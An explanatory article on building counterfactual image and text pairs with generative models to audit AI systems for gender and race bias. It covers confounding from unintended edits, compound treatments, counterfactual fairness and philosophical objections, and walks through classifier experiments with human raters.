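# Using generative models to build counterfactual test stimuli for auditing AI systems

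## What a generated counterfactual test is

A generated counterfactual test checks whether an AI system treats people or cases differently because of one attribute, such as a person's gender or the politeness of a request. The auditor starts with an original photograph or text (the source item) and uses a generative model (the generator) to produce versions of it that differ in the target attribute and, ideally, in nothing else. Two such versions make a counterfactual pair. The auditor runs both through the system under audit (the target system) and compares the outputs. The test is called counterfactual because its purpose is to find out what the system would have returned for the same item if the attribute had been different.

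An auditor might start with a photograph of a doctor whom most viewers would describe as a woman, and instruct an image editor to make the person look like a man and change nothing else. The auditor then asks a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, to recommend a salary for the person in each picture. Each picture goes in a separate query, with the same job title and short biography. If the model recommends $200,000 for the woman and $210,000 for the man, the gap is 5 percent.

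Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, ran an audit of this form. They took eight real photographs for each of six occupations, doctors among them, and made ten edited versions of each photograph, covering five racial categories and two genders. They also prepared fifty biographies per occupation, with anonymised names and neutral pronouns, and combined every portrait with every biography, which comes to 4,000 salary queries per occupation. For each occupation the gender gap is then

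Gap = (mean salary for male versions ÷ mean salary for female versions − 1) × 100%.

"Gender" in such a test means perceived gender. A generated face belongs to nobody, so it has no gender identity. The auditor varies the gender that "a casual observer" would report (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*).

The gap supports a conclusion about gender only if the editor changed nothing else. If the man in the edited copy smiles and the woman in the original does not, the smile might explain the extra $10,000. In any test of this kind, a difference in outputs could come from an unintended change rather than the attribute being tested.

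### Origins in hiring experiments

Social scientists ran such tests on employers long before anyone ran them on software. In audit studies, researchers sent pairs of actors, one White and one from a minority group, to apply for the same jobs. They matched the actors on height, weight, age, dialect and dress and trained them for days, but critics objected that two people still differ in many ways that an interviewer may notice. The actors also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally change their behavior to suit it.

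Correspondence tests replaced the actors with written applications. Researchers in the United Kingdom were using them by about 1970, and in 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan applied the method to race in the American labour market in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*. They sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each résumé either a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of the others. Random assignment let Bertrand and Mullainathan attribute the difference to the name, though a name may suggest more about a person than race.

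An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on averages over thousands of them. An audit of an AI system can avoid this problem because the model can process both versions of an item in separate sessions, with nothing carried over from one to the other.

The AI auditor is often worse off in another respect, because the attribute being tested can be hard to change on its own. Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the rest of the page unchanged, but a photograph has no separate part that can be swapped to change only the person's gender.

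### Why auditors turned to generators

Instead of editing images, auditors could collect photographs of male and female doctors and compare the average outputs, but much else in a photograph varies with gender. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured this by training classifiers to predict the gender label of pictures from which more and more information had been removed. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a classifier reached an AUC of 70.8 percent even with the person entirely hidden behind a rectangle, where 50 percent means guessing. Body pose alone, with size and position evened out, gave 58.0 percent. The average colour of the image alone gave the same score, probably because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields.

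Sorting the photographs more finely is of limited help, because the groups can still differ in other ways. Balakrishnan and colleagues looked at a well-known test set of parliamentarians' portraits whose makers had balanced it for gender and skin colour. It contained very few men with long hair and almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so a difference in results by skin colour could have been due to hair length. In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) argue that the number of possible hidden factors is unlimited, so an auditor cannot control for all of them. An auditor could photograph the same people twice, for example with and without make-up, but Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *CounterFace*, judge this impractical at any scale, and it is not an option for race or gender.

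An auditor can swap words in a text much as Bertrand and Mullainathan swapped names, which makes text look easier. Auditors of language systems have long filled in fixed templates such as "I am a [adjective] [identity label]". In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) argue that such sentences are short and unnatural, and that a word list is unlikely to reveal problems its compilers had not thought of. The results are also sensitive to wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that 33 percent of sentiment-analysis templates modified by small manual wording changes led to a different verdict on gender bias.

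### Four kinds of generator

The earliest audits with generated faces mostly used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to turn a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a picture. Balakrishnan and colleagues drew 5,000 random vectors, had a GAN called StyleGAN2 produce a face from each, and paid people to rate the faces for gender, skin tone, hair length and other attributes. They then fitted a linear model to the ratings to find, for each attribute, a direction in the space of vectors along which mainly that attribute changes. If G is the generator, z a starting point with a neutral value for gender and v the gender direction, the pair is G(z − cv) and G(z + cv), where c sets the strength of the change. The directions overlap, however. Moving along the hair-length direction to shorten the hair also made the face more masculine, so Balakrishnan and colleagues had to replace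 each direction with one at right angles to those of all the other attributes. To use an existing photograph of a doctor, the auditor must first find a vector that reproduces it, then use the reproduction in the pair instead of the photograph.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. If "female doctor" in the prompt is changed to "male doctor", the result may be a different doctor in a different room, even with the same starting noise. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) found in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that the layout of the picture depends on cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the image. Their method generates both pictures in parallel and copies the first picture's maps into the second during the early steps, when the composition forms. After that, the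 second picture follows its own prompt. Copying for too few steps lets the pictures differ too much, while copying for too many can prevent the edit from appearing. The best number of steps varies by edit, so Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, drew the share of copied steps at random between 10 and 90 percent. They worked from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", generated 100 candidates for every set of captions, and kept 170,832 of about 5.4 million images after filtering.

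Instruction-following editors take a photograph and a sentence about what to change, as in the doctor example. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained an early one on artificial data. A language model wrote about 450,000 instructions with before-and-after captions, and a diffusion model turned the captions into pictures using the map-copying method of Hertz and colleagues. The resulting editor also worked on real photographs. It has separate settings for staying close to the input and for following the instruction, which trade off against each other. Chen and colleagues used a current editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, with a prompt that lists what must stay the same, including background, clothing, pose, lighting, expression and approximate age. Listing these features does not guarantee that the editor will preserve them. *VeloEdit* (2026), which tests Flux.1 Kontext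 and Qwen-Image-Edit, attributes unwanted changes outside the edited area to errors that arise as the model reconstructs the picture. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, show an editor beautifying a person without being asked to.

For text, a language model can do the rewriting. Fryer and colleagues gave a dialogue model internet comments with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and collected up to 16 rewrites of each. They used automatic scores to remove rewrites that strayed too far from the original or still mentioned the attribute, and human raters judged the rest. Unlike a word list, the model can make several changes that fit together and can catch indirect references. In one comment about religious dress, it replaced headscarves with yarmulkes and "Muslim" with "Jewish". It also replaced "woman" with "man", presumably because mostly men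 wear yarmulkes. The new comment makes sense because gender changed along with religion, so anyone using the pair to measure the effect of religion alone would be measuring the effect of gender too.

### What a pair has to satisfy

Ramesh and colleagues, who generate pairs of faces to test face recognition systems, accept a pair only if it meets three requirements:

- Validity: the edited item is free of unnatural artefacts and still shows the same person or case. A doctor whose stethoscope melts into the coat fails.
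- Correctness: the target attribute did change. If viewers still take the edited doctor for a woman, the pair tests nothing.
- Specificity: nothing else changed. The added smile breaks this one.

They define the last two, correctness and specificity, using a list of attributes, each present (1) or absent (0). If x is the source face and g(x) is the face after an edit to attribute i, correctness requires entry i to have switched, and specificity requires a<sub>g(x)</sub>[j] = a<sub>x</sub>[j] for every other entry j. A verifier, either a person or a program, checks each candidate pair against these conditions. The formal specificity condition covers only the listed attributes, so the smiling doctor passes if smiling isn't on the list.

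Gender is hard to fit into this scheme. "The same person" cannot mean quite what it means when the edit adds sunglasses. In the doctor example, it has to mean something like a person of the same age and expression, in the same coat and corridor. It is also unclear whether a change such as shortening the doctor's hair is part of changing gender or something extra. Chen and colleagues let hairstyle change where the face would otherwise look incoherent, but another auditor could reasonably forbid it. Automated verifiers struggle with this too. *PreserveReward* (2026), which describes a model for scoring edited images, treats telling necessary changes from unintended ones as a problem that even advanced open vision-language models have not mastered. The auditor needs to decide which changes count as unintended before generating anything.

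An unintended change is anything the generator altered besides the target attribute. It becomes a confound when it also varies with the target attribute and affects the target system's output. The smile is an unintended change, but it can distort the average gap only if the salary model responds to smiles and they appear more often in either the male or the female versions. Chen and colleagues found unintended changes in expression in 12.1 percent of their edited images, so this is a realistic worry.

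Suppose the model adds $10,000 to a doctor's salary for a smile and nothing for gender. If 40 percent of the male versions smile and 10 percent of the female ones do, the audit will show men ahead by $3,000 on average, all of it due to the smile. If 25 percent of each smile, the average gap is zero. But if the smiles fall independently, exactly one of the two doctors will smile in 37.5 percent of pairs, and the salaries in those pairs will differ. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the system's answer changes, can therefore be high even when the system does not use gender.

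Comparing an untouched original with an edited copy makes confounding more likely, because only the copy contains traces of editing. Chen and colleagues leave out the originals and compare only edited versions. This reduces the problem but does not fully remove it, because a photograph of a woman needs less editing to produce the female version than the male version.

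## When a difference in output can be attributed to the changed attribute

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) describe an early audit of a smile classifier in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They edited generated faces one attribute at a time and measured how much the classifier's score changed. Their make-up edit sometimes unintentionally added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, so a large change in the score was not necessarily a response to make-up.

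### Adding up the unintended changes

If the effects simply add, the average difference between the two versions is

observed difference = τ + δ₁β₁ + δ₂β₂ + δ₃β₃ + …

τ is the effect of the target attribute. Each δ is the average size of one unintended change, and the β next to it is the effect of that change on the system's output. The table applies the formula to the salary example, using invented numbers. All differences are male versions minus female versions.

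| Feature | Average difference (δ) | Effect on salary (β) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | (the intended change) | | +$2,000 |
| Smile | 30 percentage points more often | +$10,000 per smile | +$3,000 |
| Apparent age | 2 years older | +$1,500 per year | +$3,000 |
| Visible stethoscope | 20 percentage points less often | +$5,000 if visible | −$1,000 |
| **Observed difference** | | | **+$7,000** |

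The audit would report a gap of $7,000, although gender accounts for only $2,000 of it. Unintended changes can also hide a bias. If the editor made the men look two years younger instead of two years older, the same system would show a gap of $1,000.

The auditor sees only the total in the last row of this table, and can read it as the effect of gender only if the rows for the other features add up to zero. A row contributes nothing if the editor left that feature unchanged on average (δ = 0) or if the system ignores it (β = 0). The specificity requirement is meant to secure the first condition, because auditors rarely know in advance what a system responds to.

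The formula also assumes that a smile adds the same amount for every face. Suppose the system adds $12,000 for a woman's smile and $8,000 for a man's. The 30-point difference in smiling is then worth $3,600 at the women's rate or $2,400 at the men's, and the data can't show which rate to use. Matching the smiles avoids this choice, but the gender gap will still depend on how many of the doctors smile.

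### Random and systematic changes

Unintended changes that favour neither version, like smiles that are equally common in both, cancel more closely in the average gap as the number of pairs grows. Suppose gender has no effect, and the editor's random errors move the salary difference up or down with a standard deviation of $5,000 per pair. The standard error of the average signed difference is then $5,000 divided by the square root of the number of pairs, which is $500 with 100 pairs and $50 with 10,000.

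If an auditor averages the absolute differences instead of the signed ones, the system looks sensitive to gender when it only reacts to the editor's slips. If the slips follow a bell curve, that average is about $4,000 however many pairs the auditor collects.

Now suppose the male versions also smile more often, which shifts the differences by $3,000 on average. The signed average settles at $3,000, and adding more pairs makes this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The absolute average also rises, to about $4,700. Systematic changes therefore distort both averages, while random changes distort only the absolute average.

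Flip rates also don't show which group the changes favour. If two audits of a hiring system each test 100 pairs, 12 pairs might flip in the man's favour and 2 in the woman's in the first audit, while 7 flip each way in the second. Both audits would have a flip rate of 14 percent, but men would have a net advantage of 10 percentage points in the first and none in the second. Denton and colleagues kept the direction by averaging signed changes in score and by counting flips to "smiling" separately from flips to "not smiling". *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), which studies edited prompts for language models, uses a regression coefficient for the same purpose. It also points out that a flip rate misses changes that stay on one side of the decision threshold, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

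Signed averages can also miss effects that cancel out. A system might add $5,000 to its recommendations for male surgeons and subtract $5,000 for male paediatricians. With equal numbers of each, the average gap is zero, although gender affects every recommendation. Breaking the results down by speciality would reveal this, if the auditor thinks to do it. An unsigned measure would detect the effect without a breakdown, but the auditor then needs a placebo edit, which leaves gender alone, to show how much the outputs change anyway.

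Random editing errors average out only across separately edited images, and an audit may contain fewer of these than its number of queries suggests. Chen and colleagues' 4,000 salary queries per occupation reuse 80 edited portraits, 40 of each gender, so an accidental smile in one portrait appears in all 50 queries that use it. If editing errors shift the salary difference within each pair with a standard deviation of $5,000, 40 independent pairs leave a standard error of about $800. A fresh pair for each of the 2,000 comparisons would have reduced it to about $110.

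The target system can also add randomness, because many generative models give different answers to the same input. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, warn that tests that only swap an identity term mix the effect of identity with this randomness and with cues that accompany the term. They recommend paired prompts with controlled sampling settings and random seeds.

### Compound treatments

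Even with more pairs and a better editor, changing gender would still mean changing particular words or pixels, and there are many ways to do that. In a description of a patient, an auditor could replace "male" with "female" in the first line, or leave that line out and change the pronouns. In a photograph, the editor has to give the man a particular jaw, hairline and skin texture.

Statisticians call these different versions of a treatment. A study of "losing ten kilograms" has the same problem, since dieting and illness both reduce weight but affect survival differently. Yang and colleagues use the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's term, treatment variation irrelevance, for the assumption that all versions lead to the same outcome. When this assumption fails, "the effect of gender on the output" has no single value. Yang and colleagues argue that it generally fails for prompts, because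 any wording brings its own vocabulary, syntax and word statistics along with the attribute. Following Hernán and VanderWeele, they call such an edit a compound treatment.

Suppose one editor changes only the doctor's face, and the system's output changes by $1,000. Another also shortens the hair, and the output changes by $4,000. A third adds a beard and a tie, and the output changes by $7,000. Each figure correctly describes the system's response to that edit. The average, $4,000, is the effect of gender only relative to the auditor's choice to use these three editors and weight them equally.

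Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, consider an instructor who wants to know how the wording of a course description affects enrolment. The effect of replacing one exact paragraph with another is well defined but hard to estimate, because exact paragraphs rarely recur. Knowing it would also be of little use, since nobody wants every course to carry the same paragraph. An AI auditor avoids the estimation problem by running the same two pictures through the system as often as needed. But the result is still about those two pictures, whereas a claim about gender has to cover pictures that nobody has tested.

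Yang and colleagues list three responses from the causal-inference literature. An auditor can define the edit so narrowly that the remaining versions of it no longer matter, for instance by claiming only to measure the effect of a beard. The auditor can also make the change in several ways and check that the effect is stable. Failing that, the auditor can establish when an average over versions is still meaningful. Yang and colleagues use the third approach, with paraphrases to estimate how much of the effect any rewording would produce.

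### Hidden features

Political scientists have met the same problem in experiments with voters. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) revisits a study in which 1,886 people read candidate biographies drawn from a pool of 1,246 and rated the candidates from 0 to 100. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of a military background on the ratings. Random assignment ensures that the people who read about veterans resemble those who read about other candidates, but a veteran's biography may also differ in education, marital status, family, length and level of detail, and any of these could affect the rating.

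Their formal treatment, which builds on work by Fong and Grimmer (2023), starts from the whole text X. The feature of interest is a function of the text, T = g(X), which equals 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 otherwise. A second function, H = h(X), represents everything else in the text that affects the rating (Imai and Nakamura write U for this). The researcher can read every word of X but has no list of what belongs in H. If H differs on average between texts with T = 1 and texts with T = 0, comparing the two groups gives a biased estimate of the feature's effect. In the salary table, H corresponds to all the rows below the first, including rows that nobody thought to write down.

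Imai and Nakamura stress that having a language model write candidate biographies does not by itself isolate the changed attribute. The model has learned which words occur together in real texts, so asking for a candidate with military experience may also change the candidate's education or family. Editing a single source item should introduce fewer such differences than writing two biographies from scratch, but it can still introduce them for the same reason.

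To isolate the effect of T, Imai and Nakamura need to assume separability, which means that neither T nor H is a function of the other. In principle, someone could then change either one without changing the other. Military service and the length of a biography meet this condition, as do daylight and violence in a photograph. A companion paper, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026), examines more than 9,000 protest pictures. Human raters rated the night-time pictures as more violent, but these also more often show fire, smoke and police. When Imai and Nakamura adjusted for other features, estimated from an image generator's internal representation of each picture, the apparent effect of night fell by more than half.

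Gender in a face is a harder case. Long-haired men and short-haired women exist, so hair length and perceived gender are separable in the formal sense. A full beard affects perceived gender much more strongly than hair length does. If the auditor puts the beard in H and tries to hold it fixed, there may be no convincing female version to generate.

### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known formal definition in this area does not hold everything else fixed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other observed features, U for background factors that neither A nor X causes, and Ŷ for the system's prediction. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative group a′,

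P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Checking this requires a causal model. The analyst infers the person's background U from what is known about them, sets the attribute A to the other value, and then recomputes everything that A causally influences, including X, while keeping everything else fixed.

Other writers often describe Kusner and colleagues' definition differently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes it as a change in the protected attribute alone, "everything else remaining equal". Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) read it in much the same way in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. This reading fits a typical audit pair better than it fits the original text, and a test based on it can give the opposite result from a test based on the original definition.

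In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one group like red cars more than other people, but they drive no more aggressively. Using invented numbers, let a person's taste for red cars be X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for group members and 0 for everyone else. An insurer could base premiums on X alone, or it could correct for group membership. The table shows what happens to the premium of a person outside the group when A changes from 0 to 1.

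| Pricing rule | Taste for red cars held fixed, as in an audit pair | Taste for red cars allowed to change, as in counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| $100 × X | no change | rises by $100 |
| $100 × (X − A) | falls by $100 | no change |

The first rule passes the pair test, yet it charges group members more for a preference that has nothing to do with their driving. The second rule fails the pair test because it uses group membership, but only to infer the person's aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, ordinary regression on both A and X amounts to this second rule and is counterfactually fair, while regression on X alone is not.

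The doctor's portrait raises the same issue. If the doctor had lived as a man, he might have chosen another speciality or taken less parental leave, and his biography would read differently. Chen and colleagues attach the same biography to both faces, so the gap they measure estimates the system's direct response to the picture and excludes any response to such differences in biography. A gap of zero would not establish that the system treats men and women equally in use, where their biographies do differ.

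### Whether gender or race can change alone

Holding the biography fixed assumes that gender is separate from the biography. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, dispute this using a well-known case from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of male graduate applicants and 35 percent of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to admission, which analysts interpret as discrimination, and another from sex to choice of department. Such diagrams assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the rest of the diagram.

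Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply with a comparison to religion. Going to Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it. If all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. Similarly, they argue, sex as a social category partly consists of facts such as more men applying to mathematics departments and people associating mathematics with men. An analyst who holds these facts fixed therefore changes the category under study.

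Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already made this case against the usual reading of hiring audits. A researcher may put the same high-school diploma on the résumés of a Black and a White applicant. But segregation and neglect have left large differences in average school quality, and an employer who knows this may read the same diploma differently, so matching the résumés does not make the candidates identical. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that switching race on and off makes sense only if race is something like a physical trait, a view they call scientifically outdated. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) relays a similar complaint about the test for employment discrimination used by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal modelling, which requires imagining an employee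 of a different race when "everything else had been the same".

Defenders of audits answer that nobody has to change a person's race. In Greiner and Rubin's (2011) version of this argument, which Kohler-Hausmann sets out before rejecting it, the researcher varies the race that the decision-maker perceives at a particular moment, and can hold fixed whatever came before. This suits an audit of an AI system, since a generated doctor has no past and the auditor controls everything the system receives. Denton and colleagues make a still more modest claim, describing their edits as changes to visible features such as hair colour or a beard. They refused to use the "Male" label in their dataset because an edit based on it would only shift a set of features that people commonly read as signs of gender.

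In their reply, Greiner and Rubin have to assume that how the decision-maker comes to perceive the applicant's race makes no difference, which is treatment variation irrelevance again. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, also question what such a perception contains. On a thin view, it contains little beyond skin colour or ancestry. On the thick view they defend, it brings a whole set of beliefs and stereotypes that affect how the decision-maker reads everything else in the file. They imagine a prosecutor who reads that a Black and a White suspect both have no earlier arrests. Because Black people in the United States face a higher risk of arrest, the clean record is more surprising for the Black suspect, so matching the suspects on arrests makes them differ in another respect.

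Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not want researchers to give up audits, and they accept the conclusions of many existing ones, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. In their view, these studies rest on a moral judgement that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, and researchers should state and defend that judgement.

The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of the salary table, and an auditor can still measure how a system responds to a stated change in a picture. But it weakens the inference that this response is an effect of gender. It also means that an auditor can't use statistics alone to decide which rows of the table are part of the attribute and which are confounds.

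### Hair length as a test case

Hair length shows where the two sides part. Suppose an auditor makes four versions of one doctor and the system recommends these salaries, again invented:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a woman | $200,000 | $203,000 |
| Looks like a man | $199,000 | $206,000 |

An auditor measuring the response to facial cues of gender would treat hair length as a confound and hold it fixed. Men then have a $3,000 advantage if everyone has short hair and a $1,000 disadvantage if everyone has long hair. Another auditor might define the cue as the way men and women usually present themselves, which makes hair length part of the target attribute. The gap between the long-haired woman and the short-haired man is then $6,000. Both auditors are measuring a response to a perceived cue, and they have to say which cue they mean.

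Kohler-Hausmann makes a parallel argument about skirts. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts, she writes, they differ in more than sex, because the skirt means something different on each of them. By the same reasoning, giving both doctors long hair does not control for hair. Long hair is less usual on the man than on the woman, and the missing $1,000 may be a penalty for men who depart from convention, which is itself a response to gender.

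On her view, hair length is a confound only if the system has a fair reason to act on it. A doctor's pay should not depend on a haircut, so the full $6,000 could count as evidence of discrimination. A system that recommends hair products has a fair reason to consider hair length, so the auditor should match it across images. Both sides would treat a blurred stethoscope as a confound, because the editing introduced it and it has no part in what gender means. For the haircut, the auditor can report all four salaries so that readers who disagree about the definition can make their own comparisons.

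## Experiments on image classifiers with generated pictures and human raters

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed this kind of test on image classifiers, systems that answer one fixed question about a picture, such as whether the person in it is smiling. Auditors now use better generators and test other systems, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The experiments still matter for how researchers dealt with unintended changes in the edited pictures. At first they checked the pictures themselves, and later they paid thousands of people to rate them.

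### Audits without raters

To audit a smile classifier, Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attribute labels per face. For each attribute, they took 800 faces with it and 800 without, used a second network to estimate each face's latent vector, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of vectors. They used the direction perpendicular to this boundary as the attribute's direction.

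The classifier's score changed with several edits that should have had nothing to do with smiling. Denton and colleagues judged from the pictures that the mouths had stayed the same, but they noticed that the make-up edit also changed hair and beards. To account for such side effects, they defined another measure, the average change people perceive in one feature when the edit targets another. This is the δ in the salary example, with one value for each row of the table. They left measuring it with human raters to future work.

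Joo and Kärkkäinen tried to prevent unintended changes instead. Their generator has an encoder, which compresses a photograph, and a decoder, which rebuilds the photograph from the compressed version plus a number for gender. During training, a third network learns to predict gender from the compressed version, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The decoder then has to rely on the number for gender, which the auditor can change. They also held the values for attributes such as smiling and age fixed, and pasted only the facial skin back into the photograph, which left hair, clothes and background unchanged.

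Joo and Kärkkäinen started from 64,500 photographs of people in various occupations and made seven versions of each face, with gender values from −2 (feminine) to +2 (masculine). Four commercial image-labelling services, from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, then labelled the pictures. For each label, the researchers calculated how often it appeared at each gender value, divided this by its frequency at the neutral value, and fitted a straight line. IBM's label "scientist" had a slope of 0.254, so each one-unit step towards masculine increased the label's frequency by about a quarter of its neutral value. Clarifai's "receptionist" had a slope of −0.268 and Google's "nurse" had a slope of −0.073. Changing race generally had less effect.

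Pasting back only the skin rules out haircuts as an explanation, but not make-up or stubble, which are on the skin. Gender values beyond ±1 were also outside the generator's training range. Joo and Kärkkäinen considered the faces natural and plausible, but they report no ratings by other people. Their slopes show that the services responded to the edits, but it is unknown how much of the response was to make-up.

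### Rating every face

Balakrishnan and colleagues varied perceived gender, skin colour and hair length to find out which features of a face cause gender classifiers to make mistakes. They had people rate every picture they used.

Their linear model gives each attribute j a direction n<sub>j</sub> and a surface, n<sub>j</sub>·z + b<sub>j</sub> = 0, on which the attribute is neutral. Suppose all the directions have length 1. A step of one unit along the hair direction then changes predicted hair length by 1, but it also changes predicted gender by n<sub>hair</sub>·n<sub>gender</sub>, the overlap between the two directions. If the overlap is 0.6, lengthening the hair makes the face considerably more feminine. Orthogonalisation subtracts the overlap:

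v<sub>hair</sub> = n<sub>hair</sub> − (n<sub>hair</sub>·n<sub>gender</sub>) n<sub>gender</sub>

Moving along v<sub>hair</sub> leaves predicted gender unchanged. In this example, moving one unit changes hair length by only 0.8, so the auditor has to move 25 percent further to change it by a full unit. With more attributes, the procedure removes the direction's overlap with those of all the others. It holds constant only what the linear model predicts, so the picture may still look more feminine. It also does nothing about an attribute for which nobody has fitted a direction.

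Balakrishnan and colleagues drew 1,000 random vectors and shifted each to a point where gender, skin colour and hair length were all neutral. From there they moved in both directions along each attribute, which gave a 2 × 2 × 2 grid of eight faces that they call a transect. Ideally, the faces differ only in whether they look male or female, have light or dark skin, and have short or medium-length hair.

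Paid online workers rated these 8,000 faces and the 5,000 used to find the directions. They answered eight questions about each picture, covering gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, make-up, smiling, hair length and whether the picture looked fake. Five people answered each question for each picture, giving 520,000 answers in total. The workers were paid 1.2 cents an answer, or about $6,200 altogether, and the work took about ten hours. The raters mostly agreed. For most attributes, the typical standard deviation among the five answers was about a tenth of the scale.

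Balakrishnan and colleagues labelled each picture according to the raters' judgments rather than the generator's settings. In one transect, a picture generated with a female setting counted as a man because raters saw a man. A classifier's "error" therefore meant a disagreement with the raters. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the ratings to discard faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin colour or hair length was unclear, which left 5,713 of the 8,000 faces.

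Discarding 2,287 faces broke up at least 286 of the 1,000 transects, and the remaining faces still differed in ways nobody had intended. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore did not rely on comparing complete sets. They used logistic regression to predict, from all the rated attributes, whether a classifier would get a face wrong:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

p is the probability of an error, and each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β for short hair estimates how much short hair changes the log odds of an error among faces that are alike in the other rated features. Statisticians call this covariate adjustment. If the male faces happen to smile more often, the smile coefficients should pick up the effect of smiling, so that it no longer counts towards gender.

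The adjustment works only if the equation roughly fits and includes every feature that matters, except those that the target attribute changes. If raters judge a face to be a woman's partly because of its make-up, including make-up in the equation removes part of the effect of gender. Whether that is a mistake depends on which cue the auditor wants to measure, as with hair length in the doctor's portrait.

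### Skin colour or hair length

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared their results with those from the parliamentarians' portraits, a benchmark of photographs that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used to test three commercial gender classifiers. All three did worst on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers of their own, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection meant to be more balanced, and tested them on their copy of the portraits. Both also did worst on dark-skinned women.

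The results were different on the generated faces, of which 5,335 remained after children and teenagers were excluded. Both classifiers still made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Among women with the same hair length, however, skin colour made no consistent difference. In the regression, gender, facial hair, make-up, hair length and age all had clear effects, while skin colour had a negligible one.

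They attribute this to the portraits, which include few light-skinned women with short hair, so a classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man will fail mostly on dark-skinned women. Results on the portraits suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas results on the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

Earlier work had suggested that hair mattered. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) sorted a version of the same portraits by hair length and found that IBM's Watson classifier correctly classified 92 percent of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75 percent of those with short hair. The accuracies remained unequal when the pictures were cropped to remove all visible hair, so hair length cannot fully explain the gap in the photographs.

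The two methods also have somewhat different purposes. The portraits show which people a classifier mislabels, but if it mislabels a dark-skinned woman with short hair, they don't show whether her skin tone, her hair or something else caused the error. The generated faces are meant to identify the cause. Balakrishnan and colleagues used them to test only two research classifiers. They excluded commercial systems because these can change without notice and other researchers could not retrain them.

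Here too, using human perception as the correct answer means the method can only find classifier biases that the raters do not share. If the raters and the classifier both mistake a short-haired woman for a man, the method records no error.

### Beards and earrings

Balakrishnan and colleagues found two unintended changes in their pictures. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, probably because many long-haired men in the generator's training photographs have one. Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings.

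The added beards may explain why longer hair seemed to make no difference to errors on men. Suppose, for illustration, that longer hair raises a classifier's error rate on men by 6 percentage points and a beard lowers it by 8. If the edit adds a beard to half the men, the observed effect of longer hair is 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 points. Because the raters recorded facial hair, the regression can correct for this if there are enough long-haired men without beards. But the regression uses the same hair coefficients for both genders, which mixes two opposite effects, since longer hair should reduce errors on women and increase them on men. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that hair length doesn't affect errors on men.

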